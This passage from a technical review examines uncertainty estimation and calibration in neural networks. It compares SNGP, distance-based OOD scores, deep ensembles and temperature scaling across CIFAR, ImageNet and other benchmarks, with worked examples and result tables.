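A single SNGP network is much better calibrated than an ordinary one. It is about as well calibrated as the ensemble, except on CIFAR-100, where it is much better. It also has better NLL than the ensemble on both CIFAR datasets, despite its lower accuracy. On ImageNet, the ensemble has better NLL because it is more accurate.

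Part of SNGP's advantage may come from fitting the amplitude on held-out data to minimise NLL, rather than from measuring distance. This fitting is close to temperature scaling, and the comparison includes no temperature-scaled network or ensemble. Ashukha and colleagues argue that likelihoods should be compared with every method at its best temperature.

The next table shows the AUROC for detecting inputs from unknown classes. The last two rows come from a language model that sorts chatbot requests into 150 services and a network that identifies bacteria from DNA.

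| Training data → OOD inputs | Single network | SNGP | Ensemble of ten | SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Chatbot requests → other requests | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.973 |
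| Known → unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.687 |

On image tasks, SNGP detects house numbers, which are far-OOD, better than the ensemble does, but it does worse when the unknown classes are other everyday objects, which are near-OOD. This roughly matches the theory, because near-OOD images are by definition close to the training data. On the chatbot and bacteria tasks, the two methods perform almost equally well.

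Using SNGP networks as ensemble members improves accuracy and NLL in nearly every case, which suggests that distance awareness and averaging fix partly different problems. Calibration improves less consistently. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the SNGP ensemble has less than half the ECE of an ordinary ensemble, but on clean ImageNet photographs its ECE is 0.039, against 0.017 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.013 for a single SNGP network. On familiar bacteria, the figures were 0.049, 0.014 and 0.019 respectively. Averaging lowers confidence, and these SNGP networks were already well calibrated.

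The 2022 experiments also cast doubt on the need for spectral normalisation, at least for images. In the 2020 experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10, a Gaussian-process layer alone had an ECE of 0.175, worse than an ordinary network, and adding spectral normalisation cut it to 0.090. In 2022, the layer alone had an ECE of 0.100 and full SNGP 0.099, and the layer alone was marginally better at detecting house numbers. Spectral normalisation still makes a clear difference on the chatbot task, but both papers report the same figures for that task, so the later paper does not provide a new test.

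### Other ways to measure distance

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) keeps one centre per class in feature space. It predicts the class with the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as its measure of uncertainty. To prevent feature collapse, it penalises the network during training if small changes to an input change the output too much or too little. The method is hard to scale. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100 because, with 100 classes, the estimates of the centres became too noisy.

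Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) trains a softmax classifier with spectral normalisation and then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It treats an input as probably out-of-distribution if the input's features have low density under these Gaussians.

Mahalanobis scores follow the same idea but don't require any special training. Compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix S shared by all classes. The score of an input with features z is its squared distance to the nearest class, measured relative to the usual spread of the data:

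min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features typically vary by 3 and 0.5. A deviation of 1.5 adds 0.25 to the score if it is in the first feature and 9 if it is in the second.

The DDU and Mahalanobis scores don't change the classifier's probabilities. They can flag a fox as out-of-distribution, but unlike SNGP, they don't lower the classifier's 0.95 probability for "cat".

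### Detecting unfamiliar inputs without recognising mistakes

Postels and colleagues argue that these methods' success at detecting OOD inputs from unknown classes has hidden how poor their uncertainty estimates can be under covariate shift, where the task is to identify which predictions are wrong.

Most of the methods produce a score instead of probabilities, so Postels and colleagues could not compute ECE for them. They use "calibration" to mean how well the uncertainty ranks wrong predictions above right ones, which they measure by AUROC. They tested the methods on corrupted CIFAR photographs and on street scenes from a driving simulator, where the networks label every pixel. For the simulator, they trained the networks on midday scenes and tested them on scenes with low sun, dusk or rain.

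| Uncertainty measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU does worse than the plain entropy of an ordinary network in all three comparisons, and in the simulator it does worse than guessing. AUROC is an unreliable way to compare models that make different mistakes, but the DDU network was almost exactly as accurate as the ordinary one on clean CIFAR-10, and a gap of 11 points is too large to dismiss. SNGP beats an ordinary network's entropy on CIFAR but is behind by 0.001 in the simulator, although Postels and colleagues write that it is consistently better. The ensemble beats SNGP in all three.

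They attribute this to features containing a lot of information that has no bearing on whether a prediction is right. A cat in an unusual pose on a bright red sofa may be easy to recognise but far from the training data, so a density score may flag it as uncertain. The same score may miss a likely error on a dog that looks like a cat, because the image is close to many training examples. SNGP does better because its uncertainty comes from its predicted probabilities, which also reflect how close an input is to the decision boundary.

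They also found that enforcing distance preservation more strictly did not reliably help. On rotated handwritten digits, the strength of DUQ's penalty had a correlation of −0.83 with how well the model ranked mistakes. They suspect this is because the constraints preserve pixel distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. Shifting a picture of a cat slightly to the left can change most of its pixels. This fits the later finding that spectral normalisation added almost nothing to SNGP on CIFAR.

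One possible answer is that a density score is the wrong tool for ranking mistakes. DDU keeps its softmax probabilities, so a user can rely on those for ambiguous photographs and on the density for foxes. Liu and colleagues (2022) similarly describe distance from the decision boundary and distance from the training data as equally important. They recommend the first for ambiguous inputs from a familiar source and the second for guarding against the worst case under shift, and note that SNGP combines them. This answers the objection for SNGP, but users of the other scores still have two numbers and no rule for turning them into a probability when a photograph is both blurred and ambiguous.

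### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a Gaussian-process output layer under synthetic cloud, a shift that matters in practice. The study used 16 image encoders with fixed weights, most of them large networks pretrained on satellite images or ordinary photographs. It trained a small output layer on each to classify scenes in four satellite and aerial datasets, then added cloud at five levels. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at level 3 and 15% at level 5, and almost every model became badly overconfident.

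Replacing the softmax layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the signed calibration error (average confidence minus accuracy) under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. But on clear images it tripled the ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A model that was simply less confident on every input would show a similar pattern, as SWAG did in the experiments by Seligmann and colleagues.

Ensembles of five softmax layers helped only partly. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at cloud level 3 but raised it by 0.027 at level 5. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not help at level 3, where the satellite-pretrained encoders' average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403.

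Neither result directly tests the methods in dispute. The five ensemble members all received the same features from one frozen encoder, so they could differ far less than five separately trained networks. The Gaussian process used a linear kernel because an initial distance-based one gave unstable results, so its uncertainty did not depend on distance the way SNGP's does.

The study's evidence about features is more relevant to distance awareness. Lehmann and colleagues compared how the encoders arrange a set of images before and after corruption, on a scale where 1 means the arrangement is unchanged. Encoders pretrained on satellite images averaged about 0.82, and those pretrained on ordinary photographs 0.61. Encoders whose features changed less tended to have larger increases in calibration error, and this correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of corruption and strength (median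 0.39). The pattern resembles feature collapse, because an output layer cannot respond to cloud that barely shows in the features. However, it is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the fewest overconfident errors of this kind.

### Mahalanobis distance at two scales

The other 2026 test, in Ray's *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), concerns OOD detection. Ray trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and computed a Mahalanobis score from two of its layers together, an early one that responds to texture and a late one that responds to the kind of object. A small additional network combined this score with the entropy of the prediction and the similarity to the nearest class mean.

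| OOD inputs | Plain Mahalanobis | Ensemble of five | Two-scale method |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.607 | 0.877 | 0.937 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes unlike those in CIFAR-10 | 0.575 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| Random noise | 0.856 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Average AUROC | 0.679 | 0.883 | 0.948 |

The averages overstate the new method's advantage. Ray trained the small combining network on house numbers and random noise, two of the three kinds of OOD input in the test, although the test images themselves were different. The ensemble had no such training, and Ray scored it only by the variance between its members, ignoring the uncertainty in each member's own predictions. The plain Mahalanobis score was also at a disadvantage because it used a network with 87% accuracy, compared with 93% for the two-scale network.

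Part of the claim still holds in a control experiment. A version whose combining network was trained only on noise, with no house numbers, scored 0.922 on house numbers and 0.891 on the CIFAR-100 classes. Both scores are higher than the ensemble's, the second only slightly.

Ray also added a training penalty that pulls each class's features towards their centre. It raised accuracy slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%, but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. This drop would be expected from feature collapse, since tighter classes make unusual inputs harder to distinguish. But each figure comes from a single training run, and across five runs with the penalty, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945. Ray gives no calibration results for the two-scale method on corrupted photographs, where Postels and colleagues found such scores weakest.

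## Whether averaging calibrates, and when to apply temperature scaling

Averaging worsened calibration for SNGP networks on clean ImageNet photographs, and it can do the same for ordinary networks. Averaging lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the members are overconfident enough but worsens it if they are already calibrated or underconfident.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

If an ensemble predicts "cat" for a photograph, its confidence is the average of the probabilities that its members give to "cat". A member that predicts "dog" gives a lower probability to "cat" than to "dog". The ensemble's confidence therefore can't exceed its members' average confidence, and it is lower whenever a member predicts a different class.

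Wu and Gales use this fact to show that calibrated members generally don't form a calibrated ensemble. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so the ensemble's average confidence can't exceed that accuracy. But people build ensembles because they are more accurate than their members. If calibrated members with 80% accuracy form an ensemble with 85% accuracy, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least 5 percentage points.

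An example with two networks shows how averaging can make an ensemble underconfident. The networks classify photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. Each network is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8, so each is perfectly calibrated. The two networks make their mistakes independently, on cats and dogs alike.

Both members are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of photographs and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of photographs, and are right on 0.64/0.68 = 94.1% of those. Their average there is still 0.8, because both gave 0.8, so the ensemble is underconfident by 14 points. On the other 32% of photographs, one member gives "cat" 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. The average is 0.5, which is correct because each member is right in half of these cases. The ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) is 9.6%, while each member's is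 zero.

Temperature scaling after averaging repairs this exactly. For two classes, a temperature T changes a probability p to

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

With T = 0.5, temperature scaling squares both averaged probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. An average of 0.8 becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941, and an average of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

If the two networks had been overconfident, giving 0.941 to their chosen class while being right only 80% of the time, their plain average would have been calibrated without any scaling. At the other extreme, averaging two identical networks leaves their predictions unchanged. Real ensemble members share some but not all of their mistakes, so the best temperature has to be estimated from data.

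### An exact formula for two classes

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measure the effect with a "deviation from calibration" score. Let y be 1 if the photograph shows a cat and 0 if it shows a dog, and let p be the predicted probability of "cat". The score is

DC = average of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

The term (y − p)² is the Brier score, and p(1 − p) is the Brier score the model would get on average if its probabilities were true. A positive difference indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

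This is easier to see after some algebra. Because y is either 0 or 1, the expression in square brackets equals (1 − 2p)(y − p). In terms of the confidence c in the predicted class, the score becomes

DC = average of (2c − 1)(c − r)

where r is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is therefore the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with more weight on confident predictions.

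A calibrated model always scores zero, but a miscalibrated one can too, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. For example, a model might have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy on half its inputs, and 70% confidence and 90% accuracy on the other half. The two halves contribute 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08, so the model scores zero although it is miscalibrated on both halves.

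To find the effect of averaging, expand the contribution of a single input:

y − p − 2yp + 2p²

Every term except 2p² is linear in p, so replacing the members' probabilities by their average leaves the average of those terms unchanged. The square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares, and the difference is the variance. The last term therefore falls by twice the variance of p, which gives

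DC of the ensemble = average DC of the members − Var

Here Var is the variance form of disagreement, averaged over all inputs. Half of the fall comes from a better Brier score and half from the greater uncertainty of the averaged predictions.

In the example with two networks, both members score zero. They disagree on 32% of the photographs, and each disagreement has a variance of 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, so the ensemble scores −0.32 × 0.18 = −0.058. The formula applies to any data, shifted or not. It also implies that the more the members disagree, the more overconfident they have to be for their average to score zero.

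### Scaling before or after averaging

A user can average the members' probabilities without temperature scaling, or calibrate each member separately and then average. A third option is to use one shared temperature, chosen so that the average is calibrated, to scale all the members before averaging. The last is to average first and then scale the result, which Rahaman and Thiery call pool-then-calibrate.

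In the example, calibrating each member separately changes nothing, because the members are already calibrated and their best temperature is 1. Applying a shared temperature of 0.5 before averaging calibrates the ensemble perfectly. It raises both members' confidence to 0.941, which makes each of them overconfident. Their average is then 0.941 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree. Scaling after averaging gives the same probabilities.

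Rahaman and Thiery tested three of these procedures on networks trained on all of CIFAR-100:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Members, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Plain average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Average of calibrated members | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average, then scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

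The members were overconfident, so plain averaging improved calibration. Calibrating the members before averaging more than doubled the ensemble's ECE. This follows from Wu and Gales's argument, because averaging raised accuracy to 78.4% but could not raise confidence above the calibrated members' level of about 71%.

The choice appears to matter less when measured by negative log-likelihood (NLL). Averaging improved NLL by 0.39, and scaling afterwards improved it by only another 0.012. Omitting the scaling therefore loses little in this case, but calibrating each member separately loses 0.077.

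The table doesn't include scaling with a shared temperature before averaging, which performed about as well as scaling after averaging in Rahaman and Thiery's small-data experiments. Lobacheva and colleagues also found little difference for image classifiers of many sizes, though scaling before averaging was slightly better in most cases.

One practical difference is that scaling after averaging never changes the predicted class, whereas scaling before averaging can, because a low temperature makes the average close to a majority vote. Suppose three members classify an image as "cat" or "dog" and give "cat" probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95. Their average is 0.62, so the ensemble predicts "cat". If each member is first scaled with a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.12, 0.12 and 1.00, which average 0.41, so the ensemble predicts "dog". Temperatures this low are unlikely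 in practice.

The other difference appears when members are added without refitting the temperature. If the temperature is applied before averaging, adding members always improves the expected NLL. Lobacheva and colleagues found that if it is applied after averaging, adding members could make NLL worse at high temperatures, since averaging and a high temperature both lower confidence.

### The effect depends on the members

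Wu and Gales trained four architectures on CIFAR-100 and built an ensemble of ten networks from each. The table gives ECE.

| Architecture | Single network | Plain ensemble | Ensemble, then scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-100 | 11.7% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The LeNet networks, a small design from the 1990s, were already close to calibrated, so averaging quadrupled their ECE. The DenseNets were badly overconfident, and averaging removed most of their calibration error. Studies that reported better calibration from ensembling mostly started from similarly overconfident networks.

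Rahaman and Thiery found that the best temperature after averaging was below 1 in all their experiments, so their ensembles were underconfident before scaling. Lobacheva and colleagues, however, found best temperatures both above and below 1, depending on the dataset and architecture. The best temperature also rose with network size, so even a large ensemble of large networks can be overconfident.

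The score used to fit the temperature also matters. Wu and Gales fitted the temperature to minimise ECE. For DenseNet-100, this lowered the ensemble's ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but worsened its NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting the temperature to NLL, as Rahaman and Thiery did, avoids this problem.

### Mixup makes the underconfidence worse

Mixup is a popular training method that blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% of a cat photograph and 30% of a dog photograph gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The network is rarely trained on an image with a fully certain label, so it learns to be less confident. It is often underconfident on unblended test images, and averaging the predictions of several such networks lowers confidence further.

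Rahaman and Thiery concentrated on small training sets, for which mixup is especially useful. They trained 30 networks with strong mixup on each dataset and measured ECE:

| Training set | Single network | Plain average | Average, then scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Retinal photographs, 5,000 images | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
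| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), 1,000 images | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |

Plain averaging worsened calibration on every dataset, raising ECE, but it also improved accuracy, NLL and the Brier score on all of them. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 55.3% and NLL fell from 2.18 to 1.91. Temperature scaling lowered NLL further, to 1.79.

Most of the increase in calibration error came from adding the first few members. On CIFAR-10, ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for an ensemble of four and 13.9% for an ensemble of fifteen.

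Dropping mixup would be a poor solution. Single networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with other augmentation but no mixup were very overconfident, with an ECE of about 21%. Rahaman and Thiery found that ensembles temperature-scaled after averaging did better with mixup than without it.

Averaging can also worsen calibration for methods other than deep ensembles. For SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout models trained with mixup on the full CIFAR datasets, averaging raised ECE in all four cases. The largest increase was from 4.9% to 9.1%, for dropout on CIFAR-100.

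Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. They attribute it to the combined underconfidence from averaging and from augmentation that softens the labels. Their remedy changes the training instead of the output, by applying mixup only to the classes on which the model is overconfident.

### Tuning the members for the ensemble

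Practitioners usually tune temperature and other settings on single networks, then use them for an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared this with tuning the ensemble as a whole. Their ensembles had four networks for photographs and chemical compounds, and eight for tabular data and news articles. The table gives ECE with 5% of the training data held out to fit the temperatures.

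| Task | No scaling | Each member scaled separately | Shared temperature before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Chemical compounds | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Forest types from map data | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| News topics | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The shared temperature was at least as good as separate ones on every task, but it was clearly better than no scaling only on the photographs. On the chemical compounds, where the members were graph networks, it made calibration worse. That dataset is small, with 164 compounds for fitting the temperature and 822 for testing, so both the fit and the measured ECE are noisy, but holding out 20% of the training data didn't solve the problem. Differences in NLL were small throughout. On CIFAR-10, NLL was 0.134 without scaling, 0.136 with separate temperatures and 0.133 with a shared one.

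With only 50 or 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images, the shared temperature sometimes failed badly, and the average NLL rose from 0.13 to 0.54 and 1.05 respectively. This is probably because an ensemble with 96% accuracy can get all 50 images right, and the best-fitting temperature is then close to zero, which makes every prediction almost certain. However, holding out 20% of the data left less for training and raised the error rate from 4.1% to 4.7%. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding out 1–5% usually worked best.

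Fredsgaard and Schmidt got a clearer benefit from early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. Practitioners usually apply it to each network separately, but Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried stopping all the members together when the ensemble stopped improving. The members then trained for longer, and their own NLL and calibration generally got worse. The ensemble's accuracy and NLL improved on all four tasks, and its calibration improved on three and stayed about the same on the chemical compounds. Temperature scaling afterwards brought no significant further benefit. Similarly, the members in the two-network example are overconfident, with a confidence of 0.941 and an accuracy of 80%, but their average is calibrated.

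Tuning weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had smaller and less consistent effects. The best penalty for an ensemble was usually slightly weaker than the best one for a single network. On CIFAR-10, using the ensemble's best penalty lowered its ECE from 0.9% to 0.6%. On the forest data, it reduced the error rate but raised ECE from 0.1% to 0.4%. This tuning also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a whole ensemble for every setting.

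### When members differ in kind

These results all concern ensembles whose members share an architecture and a training procedure, so no member has much more influence on the average than another. When members differ in either respect, there is a good argument for calibrating each one before averaging.

Suppose an ensemble averages an ordinary network with a "robust" one, trained to ignore backgrounds and other unreliable clues. The ordinary network has 99% confidence but only 90% accuracy, while the robust one has 95% confidence and 95% accuracy. If the ordinary network predicts "cat" and the robust one predicts "dog", the average probability of "cat" is (0.99 + 0.05)/2 = 0.52, so the ensemble predicts "cat" because the ordinary network is overconfident. If the networks are calibrated before averaging, the probability of "cat" is (0.90 + 0.05)/2 = 0.475, and the ensemble predicts "dog".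 Scaling after averaging can't correct the prediction, because it changes only the confidence.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Calibrated Ensembles Can Mitigate Accuracy Tradeoffs under Distribution Shift*. Robust networks often do better than ordinary ones on shifted data but worse on familiar data. Kumar and colleagues calibrated one network of each kind using only familiar data, then averaged their predictions. Across eleven datasets with natural shifts, the ensembles had good accuracy on both familiar and shifted data.

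Their analysis also implies that averaging should offer little protection when the ordinary network is confidently wrong. Suppose that network has learned to associate cats with sofas. If the new photographs have no sofas, it should become less confident, which gives the robust network more influence. If they show dogs on sofas, it may confidently label the dogs as cats.

Kumar and colleagues' results are about accuracy, so they don't contradict the finding that the average of calibrated members tends to be underconfident. A user can calibrate the members to give them suitable influence, average them, and then apply temperature scaling to the average.

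Calibrating before averaging doesn't always help, even when the members differ. Wu and Gales combined their four architectures with equal weights, although the LeNet ensemble had only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the others had more than 80%. Scaling only the final average gave an NLL of 0.604, while calibrating each architecture's ensemble first and then scaling the average gave a worse NLL of 0.626. The LeNet ensemble had been underconfident, so calibrating it probably gave a weak model more influence. When Wu and Gales fitted the weights to the data instead, LeNet's weight fell to 1–2%, and NLL was about 0.57 with or without calibrating first. LeNet was worse than the others, whereas the networks that Kumar and colleagues combined each did better on one kind of data.

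### Whether the correction survives shift

A temperature fitted on clean images can overcorrect when the data change. In the earlier example of two networks that always have 80% confidence, a temperature of 0.5 calibrates the ensemble on clean photographs. Suppose we keep that temperature, and blur lowers each network's accuracy but leaves its confidence unchanged.

| Accuracy of each member | Accuracy when both agree | Plain average | Average, then scaled |
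|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.1% | 80% | 94.1% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 80% | 94.1% |
| 65% | 77.5% | 80% | 94.1% |

With mild blur, which lowers accuracy to 75%, the scaled ensemble is still better calibrated than the plain one. With heavier blur, the plain ensemble's confidence almost exactly matches its accuracy, while the scaled ensemble is overconfident by 17 points. A plain ensemble's underconfidence on clean data can thus offset overconfidence caused by shift.

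Rahaman and Thiery tested temperature scaling under one shift, adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 test images. The individual members had an ECE of 6.6%. Averaging their predictions raised it to 15.1%, and scaling the average lowered it to 1.7%. Scaling also improved NLL from 1.145 to 1.059. They don't state which images they used to fit the temperature, but their general procedure takes validation images from the unused part of the training set, so these were probably clean. If so, a temperature fitted on clean images still improved calibration under this shift.

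But this was an easy test of temperature scaling. The noise lowered the ensemble's accuracy only from about 71% to 65%, and the plain ensemble remained strongly underconfident, so a temperature below 1 still corrected it in the right direction. The members had trained with strong mixup on only 1,000 images, which made the ensemble unusually underconfident to begin with. By contrast, the ensemble of Seligmann and colleagues was well calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 images but overconfident under strong corruption. A temperature fitted on the clean images would have been close to 1 and left that overconfidence in place.

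A single temperature can be a compromise even without a shift. Rahaman and Thiery sorted the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from the training set, using features from a network trained without labels. The ensemble's confidence tended to increase relative to its accuracy as images got farther from the training set, whatever the amount of mixup. One temperature either raises or lowers confidence on all images, so it can't correct both underconfidence near the training data and overconfidence far from it.

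Wu and Gales used six temperatures instead of one, choosing between them by the ensemble's confidence. Compared with a single temperature, this lowered ECE for two of their four architectures and raised it slightly for the other two. They didn't test this method under dataset shift.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a study of El Niño forecasting, trains networks to predict which of four phases, from La Niña to El Niño, the Pacific will be in over the next 24 months of a climate simulation. On simulated data from 1850 to 1949, the individual networks were well calibrated. The ensemble of 100 was more accurate than any of them but had a worse ECE than almost all of them, mainly because it was underconfident in short-range forecasts. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, the best single network also had better NLL and Brier scores than the ensemble. This advantage was partly a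 side effect of training each network on all 24 months at once. It disappeared when separate networks predicted each month, but the ensemble was still underconfident.

Scaling after averaging, with a separate temperature for each forecast month, brought the ensemble's ECE back into the range of its members' ECEs. When the members were scaled too, the ensemble's short-range scores were no longer worse than the best member's. However, the study fitted and tested these scaling temperatures only on data from 1850–1949. In its simulations of later warming, the members' forecasts got worse at every lead time, and those for more than about ten months ahead became slightly more confident. The study doesn't report whether the scaling temperatures fitted on the earlier period still suited the ensemble.

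Scaling after averaging can also appear to improve the detection of unknown classes. Rahaman and Thiery compared the entropy of predictions on CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-100 images from visually different classes. The gap in median entropy was 0.36 for the plain ensemble and 0.52 after scaling. But a temperature below 1 lowers the entropy of fairly confident predictions more than that of nearly uniform ones, so it can widen the gap without changing which images have the highest entropy. Such a temperature also raises the ensemble's confidence on the unknown classes, where any confidence is misplaced.

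## How well ensembles detect near and far out-of-distribution inputs

How well a deep ensemble separates unknown classes from known ones depends heavily on which unknown classes are used. Many early tests used far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Newer benchmarks test near-OOD and far-OOD inputs separately. On the small CIFAR datasets, an ensemble of five networks usually beats a single network using the same detection score by two or three AUROC points, but some single networks with better detection scores or training match or beat the ensemble.

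### How OpenOOD builds its tests

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, implemented 35 methods and tested them on common datasets, partly because some papers had reported only the datasets on which their own method did well. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, enlarged and corrected the benchmark. Each test starts with a classifier trained on one familiar dataset. A detector then gives every test image a score, which should separate familiar test images from images of unknown classes. These are the datasets in v1.5:

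| Familiar data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, house numbers (SVHN), Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes or 200 of them | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues grouped the unknown images by content. The near-OOD sets show individual objects, as CIFAR does, and the far-OOD sets show digits, surface patterns or whole scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same larger collection of photographs, so a detector can't tell them apart by image style.

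ImageNet's classes are so varied that it is difficult to sort out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets into near and far by content. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted them by how well existing detectors performed, and labelled the hard ones near-OOD. Detectors are therefore bound to score lower on ImageNet's near-OOD datasets, and the gap is weak evidence that similarity to the training data causes the difficulty. The groups also differ between versions of the benchmark, since Yang and colleagues had only Textures, digits and house numbers in ImageNet's far-OOD group, whereas v1.5 also puts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O there.

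Out-of-distribution test sets must not contain classes from the training data. If Tiny ImageNet includes a cat, the benchmark penalizes a CIFAR-10 detector for correctly treating it as familiar. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. Some overlap remains between the two CIFAR datasets. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) point out in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that CIFAR-10's "automobile" class contains many vans, which also appear under "bus" in CIFAR-100.

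Many detectors have settings to tune, and researchers often used to tune them on the test images. Zhang and colleagues set aside separate validation data. For CIFAR, they use 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 unknown images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that the test leaves out. For the full ImageNet, they use 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 unknown images from OpenImage-O. This is a big improvement, but the unknown validation images still come from the same collections as some of the test images, and a real user would not have validation images from the same source as the unknown inputs.

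Careless image processing can also make a test unreliable. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) found that a popular set of scene photographs contained resizing artefacts. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 0.982 for a Mahalanobis detector on these images, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. When Kim and colleagues resized the photographs properly and trained on 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes, the detector scored 0.518, barely better than guessing.

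### Ensembles against single networks

The benchmark's main v1.5 results don't include a plain deep ensemble, but *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) trained ensembles of five 18-layer residual networks with the benchmark's procedure. The table compares the AUROCs of these ensembles with those of single networks from Zhang and colleagues. The two studies trained their networks separately, but their individual networks are about equally accurate.

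| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Ensemble of five, confidence | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.826 | 0.806 |
| Single network, largest logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.811 | 0.797 |
| Ensemble of five, largest average logit | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.820 |
| Single network, nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
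| Single network, outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 |

With confidence as the score, the ensemble is 2 to 3 points better than the single network in every column. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) reports AUROCs for another ensemble of five on CIFAR-10 that are almost the same for near-OOD inputs (0.911) and slightly better for far-OOD inputs (0.946). An AUROC of 0.911 still means that, in about one of every eleven pairs of a known and an unknown image, the detector ranks the unknown image as more likely to be in-distribution.

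When confidence is the score, networks trained on CIFAR-100 detect the far-OOD images no better than the near-OOD ones, possibly because the far-OOD images look very different from the training data to a person but the network doesn't represent them that way. Kim and colleagues found that their networks, trained on part of CIFAR-100, tended to classify pictures of textures as "forest".

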